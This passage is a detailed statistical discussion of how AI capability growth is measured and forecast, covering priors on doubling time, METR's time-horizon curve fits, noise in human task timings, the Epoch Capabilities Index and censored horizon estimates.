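With Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, the effect is less predictable, because it is the last model in the old trend and the first in the new slope. If METR overestimated that model's horizon, the old trend would be too steep and the new slope too shallow. The two errors would partly cancel, and the stated interval could even be too wide. In either case, the calculation gives the evidence the wrong weights.

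The forecaster can avoid this by keeping the March 2025 trend as the prior and using only later models as data. If the trend line was at 60 minutes when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts 146 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later. METR measured 320 minutes. The difference between the two figures is the new evidence, and how much it should change the estimate depends on the uncertainty in both the prediction and the measurement.

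A forecaster's memory of the data can also influence the prior. Erdil and colleagues warn against a "double update", in which a forecaster chooses a prior that feels sensible because they have already seen the data. Anyone who now finds a doubling time of about four months a natural starting point has probably seen METR's recent results. A prior written down before those results came out is safer, as is one based on a reference class that excludes them.

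### Weak priors or reference classes

For this reason, Erdil and colleagues recommend weak priors such as the half-Cauchy unless there are good independent grounds for a narrower one. Even then, they suggest it may be more principled to start with the weak prior and add those grounds as explicit evidence, so that others can see how much each contributes. A weak prior also leaves room for surprising results, which matters in a field with few precedents.

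Davidson came to distrust priors based on simplicity or symmetry, and he advises forecasters to use reference classes instead wherever possible. Laplace's flat prior is simple and symmetric, but it gave a 50% chance of AGI in the first year. The 13% chance that r exceeds 10 is a milder example of the same problem. When data are scarce, the implausible parts of a prior remain in the posterior.

The weakness of reference classes is that someone has to choose them. Davidson's reviewers proposed others, such as hard business problems and ancient ambitions like immortality, which would have given different answers. His preferred range for the first-trial probability spans a factor of ten.

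The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a reference class is the kind of independent ground that Erdil and colleagues allow. The remaining disagreement is about how much data there is. METR has measured the time horizons of many models, so a weak prior does little harm when estimating how fast time horizons grow. The case for reference classes is much stronger for r or the date of AGI, where a forecaster may have a single observation or none.

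### Two checks

A forecaster can test a prior by simulating from it before using any data. The forecaster draws a growth rate at random from the prior, calculates the future it would produce, and repeats this a few thousand times. If many of the simulated futures are absurd, the prior needs changing. For example, AGI arrives in the first year in half of the histories simulated from Laplace's rule. The forecaster has to judge absurdity by what they knew beforehand, because adjusting the prior until the simulations match the actual data would use those data twice.

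The other check is to refit with different reasonable priors and see how much the answer changes. The table applies both checks to five priors from this section and the worked example. The simulated horizon is the median after five years of growth from one hour, counting 40 hours as a week and 2,000 hours as a year. The last two columns give posterior doubling times, the first from the two Anthropic models and the second from METR's trend since 2023.

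| Prior | Simulated horizon after five years | Posterior from two models (95% interval) | Posterior from trend since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on doubling time, 2 to 24 months | 3 working days | 147 days (81–557) | 134 days |
| Flat on the logarithm, same limits | 10 working weeks | 125 days (76–361) | 132 days |
| Flat on growth rate, same limits | 39 working years | 113 days (73–254) | 131 days |
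| Four software fields | 1 working day | 160 days (85–799) | 135 days |
| Normal, 1.8 ± 0.6 doublings a year | 13 working weeks | 164 days (114–296) | 140 days |

The three flat priors have the same limits, but the typical forecasts they imply range from a few days of work to most of a career. With two models as data, the posterior medians differ by 51 days, and the slow end of the interval ranges from 254 to 799 days depending on the prior. A forecaster with so little data should report results under several priors. With the longer trend, the medians differ by only 9 days, and the normal prior, the narrowest of the five, pulls the estimate furthest from the measured 131 days.

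Comparing each parameter's posterior with its prior shows which estimates the data barely changed. In the Bayesian refit of METR's data, for example, one growth curve becomes infinite at a certain date, and the posterior for that date stayed close to the prior.

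## Turning test results into a capability estimate

The two horizons in the worked example were estimates. METR observes only whether an AI system passed or failed each attempt at each task, and it needs a likelihood to turn those results into a horizon. That likelihood requires assumptions about how success depends on task length, how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and how much information a repeated attempt adds.

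### METR's logistic curve

METR assumes that a system's chance of success, $p$, depends only on the length $t$ of the task. The formula in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ln h - \ln t]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the system's 50% horizon, and the slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve is easier to use when written as odds:

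$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

At $t = h$ the odds are even. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is $h / 4^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose a system passes six of eight attempts at a half-hour task and two of eight at a two-hour task. With a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the curve gives success rates of 67% and 33% on the two tasks. With a two-hour horizon and the same slope, it gives 80% and 50%. The product of the probabilities of all sixteen results is 2.3 times as high with the one-hour horizon. The best fit has a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1.58, which reproduces the observed 75% and 25%. The 80% horizon is then $60/4^{1/1.58} = 25$ minutes. With a slope of 1 it would be 15 minutes, so an error in the slope changes the 80% horizon even when the 50% horizon is right.

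METR fits this curve to each system separately, usually using the results of eight attempts at each task. The 228 tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a family of $n$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A family of sixteen puzzles therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR's bootstrap redraws these families before it redraws tasks and attempts. It draws 79 times at random from the 79 families, putting each back after drawing it, so a typical draw omits about 29 families and repeats others. Redrawing only the attempts would show how much luck affected a system's results on these particular tasks. Redrawing families also shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks METR happened to write. This dependence is large for the strongest systems, because few of the tasks are long enough to be hard for them.

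### How the shape of the curve affects the horizon

In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, the statistician Alexander Barry explains the penalty that had distorted the January horizons. METR's software had been subtracting a multiple of $\beta^2$ from the log-likelihood. This unintentionally gave the slope $\beta$ the equivalent of a normal prior centred on zero, the value at which task length makes no difference to success.

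A strong system passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones. The penalty flattened the curve and moved that point to even longer tasks, so the correction lowered recent systems' 50% horizons. For weak systems, the penalty had mostly lowered the 50% horizon, and it had lowered 80% horizons for nearly all systems.

Occasional failures on trivial tasks also flatten the curve, even without a penalty. A system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1 should fail a one-minute task about once in 721 attempts. With a slope of 0.6, it should fail about once in 53. Each failure is about 14 times as likely under the shallower curve, so a few can change the estimate for tasks hundreds of times longer.

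Barry showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, by replacing all its results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes and refitting the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

He then tried other curves. One capped the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for a few careless failures, and others had thicker tails or followed the data without a fixed formula. Across the reasonable choices, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems, so METR's published figures for them are probably near the high end of what the results support. Estimates for older systems, whose horizons lie well inside the range of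 task lengths, generally changed less.

To compare the curves, Barry withheld one task family at a time and predicted each system's results on it from its results on the rest. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with a single slope shared by all systems. He arrived at this curve by penalising slopes for differing from their average instead of from zero. The predictions improved as he strengthened the penalty, until every system had the same slope. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently added more noise than information.

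If all systems share the same slope $\beta$, the factor $4^{1/\beta}$ is the same for all of them, so their 80% horizons are their 50% horizons divided by a constant. The 80% horizons therefore have the same doubling time as the 50% horizons and provide no additional evidence about it.

### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

METR uses human time as a substitute for difficulty. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate difficulty from the test results themselves. If 20 of 26 AI systems pass one task and only three pass another, the second is harder for AI systems, even if people need an hour for both. The standard version gives every test taker an ability and every item a difficulty and a slope:

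$$p = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{task}}\,[\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}]\big)$$

METR's version replaces each task's difficulty with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, and has a slope for each AI system instead of each task. Ability is then expressed in minutes, and one system's horizon doesn't depend on how other systems performed. But the formula has no term for differences between tasks that take humans the same amount of time.

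Jonas Moss includes that difference in his Bayesian refit, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, plus a random deviation for each task. The deviations turned out to be large, and by his account a sizable share of the tasks are as hard as typical tasks that take humans 22 times as long.

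With this much variation, "80% horizon" can mean two things. What Moss calls the typical horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly drawn task of that length.

An invented example shows how the 80% horizon for tasks of typical difficulty can differ from the 80% horizon for randomly chosen tasks. A system has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, so its typical 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Suppose that half the tasks of any given length are of average difficulty, a quarter are as easy as tasks a sixteenth as long, and a quarter are as hard as tasks sixteen times as long. At 15 minutes, the system passes 80% of the average tasks, 98% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its chance on a random 15-minute task is only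 70%, and it reaches 80% only when tasks are about 6 minutes long. The chance is lower on random tasks because easy tasks can raise a success rate of 80% by at most 20 points, while hard tasks can lower it by up to 80. At 50% the two effects cancel, so both definitions give the same 50% horizon.

In Moss's fit, the typical and marginal 80% horizons differ by roughly a factor of ten, and by more for some systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had originally reported about 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR had reported something close to the typical figure, but that users care about the marginal one because they don't know in advance whether a task is unusually hard. If so, METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

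Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, disagreed with Moss that METR's horizons are typical. He pointed out that when METR fits its curve, the results at one hour include every attempt at every one-hour task, whether hard or easy. METR never calculates an average difficulty for a given length, so its method is closer to the marginal definition. Barry agreed, and added that a curve without a separate term for difficulty should absorb the variation in difficulty into its slope. Moss conceded that the horizons were not typical, but doubted that they were marginal either, because a marginal horizon requires averaging over difficulty explicitly.

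The concession answers the charge that METR used the wrong definition, but the length of the 80% horizons is still unsettled. Barry had fitted his own Bayesian model, which also used the marginal definition, to results from METR's older suite. For recent leading systems, its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were many times shorter than METR's. Barry suspected the difference came from tasks that nobody had timed, whose lengths METR had estimated. Moss used one spread for all tasks, so his model treated errors in the estimated lengths as differences in difficulty. Barry treated timed and untimed tasks separately and calculated horizons only for the timed ones. Moss thought this explanation was plausible.

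A marginal 80% horizon is therefore very sensitive to the estimated spread of difficulty, which the existing timings don't determine well. The effect on growth is much smaller. If the gap between the two definitions is 26-fold for every system, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it amounts to 4.7 doublings, or about 20 months at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. In his fit with steady exponential growth, the doubling time is the same under both definitions, and AI systems reach a typical 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 and a marginal one in October 2030.

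### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Moss kept the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian dropped it in their reanalysis of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They started from Barry's shared-slope curve, which did better than METR's original method on eleven of their twelve measures. Their first model replaces the straight line with a smooth curve, shared by all systems, that can vary in steepness but never falls. Their second model adds random differences in difficulty between tasks and between task families.

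The second model also allows repeated attempts at a task to have similar results. If success depended only on task length and every attempt were independent, a system's attempts at a task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happens 83% of the time. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour therefore more often passes some one-hour tasks every time and fails others every time than has an even chance on each. If it did have an even chance on a task, eight attempts would all have the same result less than 1% of the time.

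Repeated attempts are consequently worth less than their number suggests. If the results of any two attempts at the same task have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ attempts contain as much information about the success rate as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, eight attempts are worth only 1.8. A likelihood that multiplies all eight together as if they were independent is too confident, and METR would learn more from new tasks than from further attempts at old ones.

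The fitted difficulty rose roughly in a straight line, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. To test predictions on withheld task families, Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their twelve measures combine four ways of scoring the predictions with three ways of weighting the tasks. One of the scores is the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the result. A prediction of 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

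The evidence for the new models' advantage comes from pooling all twelve systems, because the margin of error for most individual systems is too wide to show a difference. The six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes account for much of the gain, and they date from around the time of GPT-4. The three fitted curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the latest horizons.

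It also changes what a tenfold rise in the horizon means. On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first step is much easier. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by one unit each time task length doubles, but by only a quarter of a unit per doubling between 3 and 30 minutes. A tenfold rise is about 3.3 doublings, so the first step takes about 0.8 units of ability and the second takes 3.3. If ability grew by 3.3 units a year, AI systems would make the first step in three months and the second in a year.

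A forecaster who looked only at the horizons would see very fast growth followed by a slowdown, even though ability had grown steadily. Horizons in the flat stretch are also harder to estimate. With the same numbers, an error of 0.3 units in a system's ability changes its horizon by a factor of 2.3 inside the stretch, compared with 23% outside it.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute METR's exponential trend, and one of their results partly supports it. They rescaled the abilities from their second model to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, and they matched the chart visibly better than the new model's own time horizons did. METR's method may therefore have measured ability quite well but converted it into minutes less accurately. This is mostly reassuring about the growth rate, since steady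 growth on METR's chart would then reflect steady growth in ability. But judging which jobs an AI system can do depends on converting ability into minutes accurately.

Longer tasks could make the conversion worse. Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite, and a method that assumes a straight line cannot reveal a new flat or steep stretch. This already matters because METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

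### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI avoids the conversion into minutes altogether. It applies the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of AI system $m$, which is its ECI. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A system should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a system needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points.

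AI systems tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare systems that have no test in common. In an invented example, two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and the older one has a difficulty of 120. System A scores 50% on the older benchmark, so its capability is 120. System B scores 88% on it, which puts B at 140. B also scores 50% on the newer benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 140 too. System C has only taken the newer benchmark and scores 73%, which puts C at 150, 30 points ahead of A.

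Epoch AI doesn't know any benchmark's difficulty in advance, so it estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presented the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. That version chose the values that minimized squared errors. The current one is fully Bayesian, with flat priors on capability and difficulty.

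Test results alone don't determine the scale, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. So does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Within each benchmark, the noise modeled in the likelihood is largest for scores near 50%, but these scores are still the most informative because the curve is steepest there. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a typical error of 10 percentage points at its midpoint, a score of 50% locates a system's capability to within about 4 ECI points, a score of 90% to within about 7, and a score of 99% to within about 20. Epoch AI therefore includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

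The ECI covers more kinds of work than the time horizon does, including mathematics and general reasoning. It doesn't use human timings, so errors in task length can't affect it. Epoch AI can also add harder benchmarks as AI systems master the old ones, as long as enough systems take both.

An Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score is harder to interpret than a time horizon. A five-hour horizon gives at least a rough idea of what a system can do, whereas an ECI of 150 only places it relative to other systems. Converting between the two measures relies on a correlation. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons from their capability scores and accounted for 85% of its variation. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. This relationship may not hold for later systems.

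The ECI also loses the detail of individual tasks. An average score of 50% doesn't show whether a system passes the same half of the tasks every time, which METR's data do show. Using averages also makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions were the same. Since Epoch AI estimates everything together, a system's ECI can change when other systems take new tests.

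A single capability number is a simplification. When Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, the average rank correlation between pairs was 0.73, so systems that do well on one usually do well on others, with many exceptions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI also calculates versions of the ECI for particular subjects, but it scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, they therefore can't be used to compare long-term rates of progress between subjects.

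Estimates of growth depend above all on whether a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. Equal steps on the ECI are equal in that, on any given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds corresponding to the expected score by the same factor. Ten points multiply them by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML, wherever a system starts. This definition is consistent, but it depends on the logistic curve. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale relative to another and still rank the AI systems in the same order.

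METR's November 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic relied on equal intervals. It used the version of the ECI that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The true acceleration would be smaller if points near the top of the scale represented less progress than points lower down, and larger if they represented more.

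## Correcting for noisy task lengths and tests that are too easy

To express an AI system's ability in minutes, METR needs to know how long each task takes people, and it knows this only roughly. In his March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated the size of the errors. Where several engineers had finished the same task, he compared their times and concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. For some tasks, METR had both an expert's estimate and later human timings, from which he concluded that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of about 4.

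On a natural-log scale, these factors correspond to standard deviations of 0.78 and 1.05. Averaging the timings from four successful attempts reduces the standard deviation to $0.78/\sqrt{4} = 0.39$, so 80% of the averages land within a factor of about 1.6. But most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings, only an estimate.

### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded

Suppose an expert estimates that a task would take 16 hours. Similar tasks have a median length of 4 hours, and the natural logarithm of their length has a standard deviation of 1.0, so about two thirds take between 1.5 and 11 hours. Few such tasks take 16 hours. Many more take 6 or 8 hours, and an expert could easily have overestimated one of those.

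The precision formula from the two-model update gives the best guess. The group of similar tasks serves as the prior, and the expert's estimate is the measurement. With $\tau$ for the spread of true lengths and $s$ for the noise, the estimate gets a weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2} = \frac{1.0^2}{1.0^2 + 1.05^2} = 0.476$$

On a log scale, the recorded 16 hours is $\ln(16/4) = 1.386$ above the group's centre of 4 hours, and 0.476 of that distance is 0.659. The best guess is therefore $4 \times e^{0.659} = 7.7$ hours, about half the recorded length. The uncertainty is still large, with a 95% range from 1.9 to 32 hours, but there is an 84% chance that the task takes less than 16 hours. If four engineers had finished the task in an average of 16 hours, the best guess would be 13.3 hours.

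Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It works in both directions, so a task from the same group estimated at 1 hour probably takes about 2 hours. The result depends on the choice of group. If similar tasks centred on 1 hour instead of 4, the best guess for the 16-hour task would be 3.7 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the expert's error is unrelated to the task's true length. But an expert who knows that most tasks of this kind take about 4 hours may already have lowered the estimate to account for this, and shrinking it again would make the task look too short.

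### How noise flattens the success curve

Noise in task lengths also flattens the curve that links success to length, so success appears to depend less on length than it really does. Many tasks recorded as 16 hours long really take 6 or 8 hours, so AI systems pass more of them than they would if the tasks truly took 16 hours. Some tasks recorded as very short really take longer, so AI systems fail more of them than expected.

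For a straight line, the fitted slope equals the true slope multiplied by $\lambda$, the same fraction as in the shrinkage calculation. Within the group of 4-hour tasks, noise would remove more than half of the slope. Noise matters less across METR's whole suite because its tasks run from about a second to 30 hours. If the logarithms of the true lengths had a standard deviation of 2.5, for example, noise of 1.05 would reduce the slope by 15%. The rule is only approximate for METR's logistic curve.

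A flatter curve must still match the system's overall success rate, so it pivots around a point among the tasks that are neither very easy nor nearly impossible for that system. Suppose a hypothetical system has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6, which together imply an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If the curve pivots at 2 hours because the suite has few longer tasks, flattening it by 15% raises the 50% horizon to 10.2 hours and lowers the 80% horizon to 40 minutes.

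For a weaker system, the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% horizon. That horizon is then close to the pivot, so noise hardly moves it. This fits Barry's finding that noise barely affected 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5 but consistently lowered 80% horizons.

Whether to correct the curve depends on how a forecaster wants to use it. A company might use its engineers' estimates of how long a job would take to decide whether to give it to an AI system. If those estimates are about as noisy as METR's and the jobs are similar, the flattened curve gives the right success rate for jobs the engineers estimate at 16 hours. A forecaster who wants to know what AI systems can do on jobs that really take 16 hours needs the corrected curve.

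### Treating true length as an unknown

The most thorough remedy is to include the true lengths in the statistical model. Let $x_i$ be the recorded log length of task $i$ and $t_i$ its true log length. The model has three parts:

$$t_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad x_i \sim N(t_i, s_i^2), \qquad p_{ij} = \sigma\big(\beta_j[\ln h_j - t_i]\big)$$

The first part describes the spread of true lengths. The second describes the noise in the recorded lengths, where $s_i$ is $0.78/\sqrt{n}$ for a task that $n$ engineers finished and 1.05 for a task with only an estimate. The third is the usual success curve, with the true length in place of the recorded one. Sampling from the joint posterior of all the lengths, horizons and slopes then gives each horizon a spread that includes the uncertainty about the task lengths.

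In such a model, the AI systems' results also provide evidence about the tasks. Suppose a system with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 1 passes the task the expert estimated would take 16 hours. This single success lowers the best guess for the task's length from 7.7 hours to about 5.7.

That inference could be wrong, because the task may take people 16 hours and still be easy for AI systems. A good model needs a separate term for how difficult a task is for AI systems, and it can distinguish this difficulty from timing errors only if the forecaster knows from another source how large those errors are. Timing people repeatedly on the same task provides that information for some tasks, which is one reason METR gains more from repeat timings than the average alone would suggest.

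When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and the trend, the horizons' confidence intervals became only 14% wider, because the small number of tasks already creates so much sampling noise. Wider intervals do not correct the overestimation of long tasks, however, because that is a bias.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

Barry estimated the bias with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The method involves adding more noise to the recorded lengths and seeing how the results change, because the existing noise can't be removed.

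He began by multiplying each recorded length by a random factor. Its variance was a chosen multiple, $\lambda$, of the noise variance already present in that length. (This $\lambda$ is a noise level, not the shrinkage weight above.) He left the very short tasks alone, because METR had timed them differently and they hardly affect the result. He made 200 altered copies of the dataset at each noise level and refitted the success curve to every copy. Then he fitted an exponential relation between added noise and the horizon:

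$$\frac{\text{horizon with added noise}}{\text{reported horizon}} = e^{b\lambda}$$

The total noise variance in an altered dataset is $1 + \lambda$ times the original, so $\lambda = -1$ corresponds to no noise. The corrected horizon is therefore the reported horizon multiplied by $e^{-b}$. For example, if doubling the noise variance raised a 10-hour horizon to 14.3 hours, removing the noise would lower it to 7 hours.

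This is the source of METR's rough estimate that leading 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible. The range is wide because the simulation results varied greatly. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the middle 95% of results for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from no change to an increase of 150%. That increase multiplies the horizon by 2.5, so extrapolating backwards to remove the existing noise means dividing by 2.5, a cut of 60%.

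The correction also brought estimates from different versions of the success curve closer together. Before it, four versions put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon between about 8.4 and 12 hours. Afterwards, all four put it between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The curve with one slope shared by all systems had given the lowest estimate before the correction, and that estimate fell by only 6%, compared with 36% for METR's standard curve. The shared-slope curve also predicts withheld tasks best, and a forecaster who uses it gets much of the noise correction without SIMEX.

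SIMEX extends a trend into a region with no data, which can go wrong. Under the straight-line rule, with a spread of 1.0 and noise of 1.05, the fitted slope is 0.476 of the true slope, and doubling the noise variance lowers it to 0.312. An exponential curve through these two points, extended back to zero noise, gives 0.73 of the true slope, so it recovers only about half of what the noise removed.

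Barry also tried a cruder check, capping all recorded task lengths at 8 hours. This lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, but some stayed above 8 hours. Wildly exaggerated lengths for a few tasks therefore can't be the main reason the leading horizons are so long.

Other errors in the human times make the horizons too short. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, although an engineer who gives up after ten hours would have needed longer than that to finish. Writing for METR, one of the main researchers behind the original paper explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so counting every failure as evidence of a longer task would overcorrect. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Combined with a 30% cut for noise, this would leave a leading system's horizon between 10% below and 3% above METR's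 figure.

METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher, according to the same METR author. Either is valid, but a forecaster who compares horizons from different test suites should check that they use the same mean.

Errors in task length affect the estimated doubling time mainly if they grow with task length. METR may have assigned its harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but could not test with the public data. If this made the longest tasks look half as long as they would be for a typical engineer, the long-run trend would hardly change, but a recent trend measured as rising from 1 hour to 16 hours would miss one doubling in five.

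### Replacing each measurement with its expected true value

Regression calibration is simpler than SIMEX. A forecaster first estimates the variance of the noise and subtracts it from the variance of the recorded log lengths to get the variance of the true log lengths. The forecaster then shrinks every recorded length, as in the earlier example where 16 hours becomes 7.7, and fits the curve to the new lengths. This compresses the horizontal scale by just enough to restore the slope of a straight line, but the correction is only approximate for a logistic curve.

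The same problem arises when a capability score is an explanatory variable, as in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which estimates how fast the price of AI services has fallen for a given level of capability. The paper regresses the logarithm of each model's price on its capability score and the month. If errors in the scores flatten the estimated relation between capability and price, the price index adjusts too little for improvements in quality, and prices appear to fall more slowly than they did.

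Zhu estimates capability from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models, some of which have far more scores than others. The standard errors of the estimates range from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. Regression calibration pulls each estimate toward the average for models released in the same month, and it pulls noisier estimates further. In Zhu's main version, the variance of true capability among models released in the same month is 0.275. Calibration therefore preserves more than 99% of the distance from the monthly average for the best-measured model, 94% for a typical model, and about 2% for the worst-measured model.

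The third treatment, besides regression calibration and simply ignoring the error, uses plausible values. These are random draws from each model's posterior distribution, so a well-measured model gets nearly the same value every time and a poorly measured one gets widely scattered values. Zhu draws 20 values per model, calculates the whole price index once for each set of draws, and averages the 20 results. The variance of the average combines two parts:

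$$V = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{20}\right)B$$

Here $W$ is the average variance within a single calculation, and $B$ is the variance between the 20 results. If the capability scores were exact, all 20 results would agree and $B$ would be zero.

Plausible values account for uncertainty well, but they can introduce bias. Zhu drew them from the benchmark scores alone, so the random part of each draw is unrelated to the model's price and adds noise to the explanatory variable. With the draws, the estimated effect of capability on price fell to 0.61 times its value without them. Including prices in the model that generates the draws would address this, but it would also make the capability estimates depend partly on price.

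The choice of treatment changed the results considerably, as the annual falls in price show. Negative numbers in the table mean a price rise.

| Treatment of error | All ten linking benchmarks (95% interval) | Without six suspect benchmarks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 40% (10 to 59) | 29% (−19 to 55) |
| Regression calibration | 53% (35 to 66) | 30% (0 to 51) |
| Error ignored | 59% (45 to 70) | 32% (4 to 51) |

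Under all three treatments, prices fell much faster than the 7% a year that statisticians get by following each model's own price, but the estimated rate differs between treatments. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct for these data, but chose the plausible-values treatment before seeing the results and reports the other two alongside it. The interval for regression calibration is narrower partly because it leaves out the uncertainty in capability.

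The linking benchmarks, which put older and newer models on one scale, mattered as much as the treatment. Six of them showed signs that models might have seen the questions during training. Removing these six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it changed the distances between models and roughly halved the estimated fall in log price under two of the treatments. A growth rate also depends on those distances, so a stable ranking doesn't validate it.

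In a growth estimate, capability is usually the outcome and the release date is the explanatory variable. Release dates are known exactly, so errors in the scores add scatter without flattening the trend. A forecaster can draw 20 sets of capability scores, fit the trend to each, and combine the results by the same formula. The draws must not come from a prior that pulls every system towards a common average, which would make early systems look too strong and recent ones too weak. The flat priors behind the Epoch Capabilities Index avoid this. A regression of revenue or uplift on capability would have the same problem as Zhu's index.

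### Horizons that are only known to exceed a limit

When a test is too easy for a model, it can show only that the model's ability exceeds some limit, not by how much. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In May 2026, it therefore reported the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". Statisticians call such a result a censored observation.

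Let $\mu(g)$ be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon that a growth rate $g$ predicts, $c$ the logarithm of 16 hours, and $s$ the combined standard deviation of measurement error and scatter around the trend. A forecaster who enters 16 hours as an ordinary measurement uses the height of a bell curve:

$$p(y = c \mid g) = \frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c - \mu(g)}{s}\right)$$

The correct term for a lower bound is the whole area of the bell curve above the limit:

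$$p(y \ge c \mid g) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(g) - c}{s}\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The table compares the two for an assumed $s$ of 0.8 doublings, with the first scaled to a peak of 1.

| Horizon predicted by the trend | Likelihood if 16 hours is a measurement | Likelihood if 16 hours is a lower bound |
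|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 16 hours | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 32 hours | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 64 hours | 0.04 | 0.99 |

If "at least 16 hours" is entered as a measurement of 16 hours, it becomes strong evidence against a trend that predicts 64 hours, even though that trend fits the observation almost perfectly. The observation is a lower bound, so it is evidence only against trends that grow too slowly to reach 16 hours.

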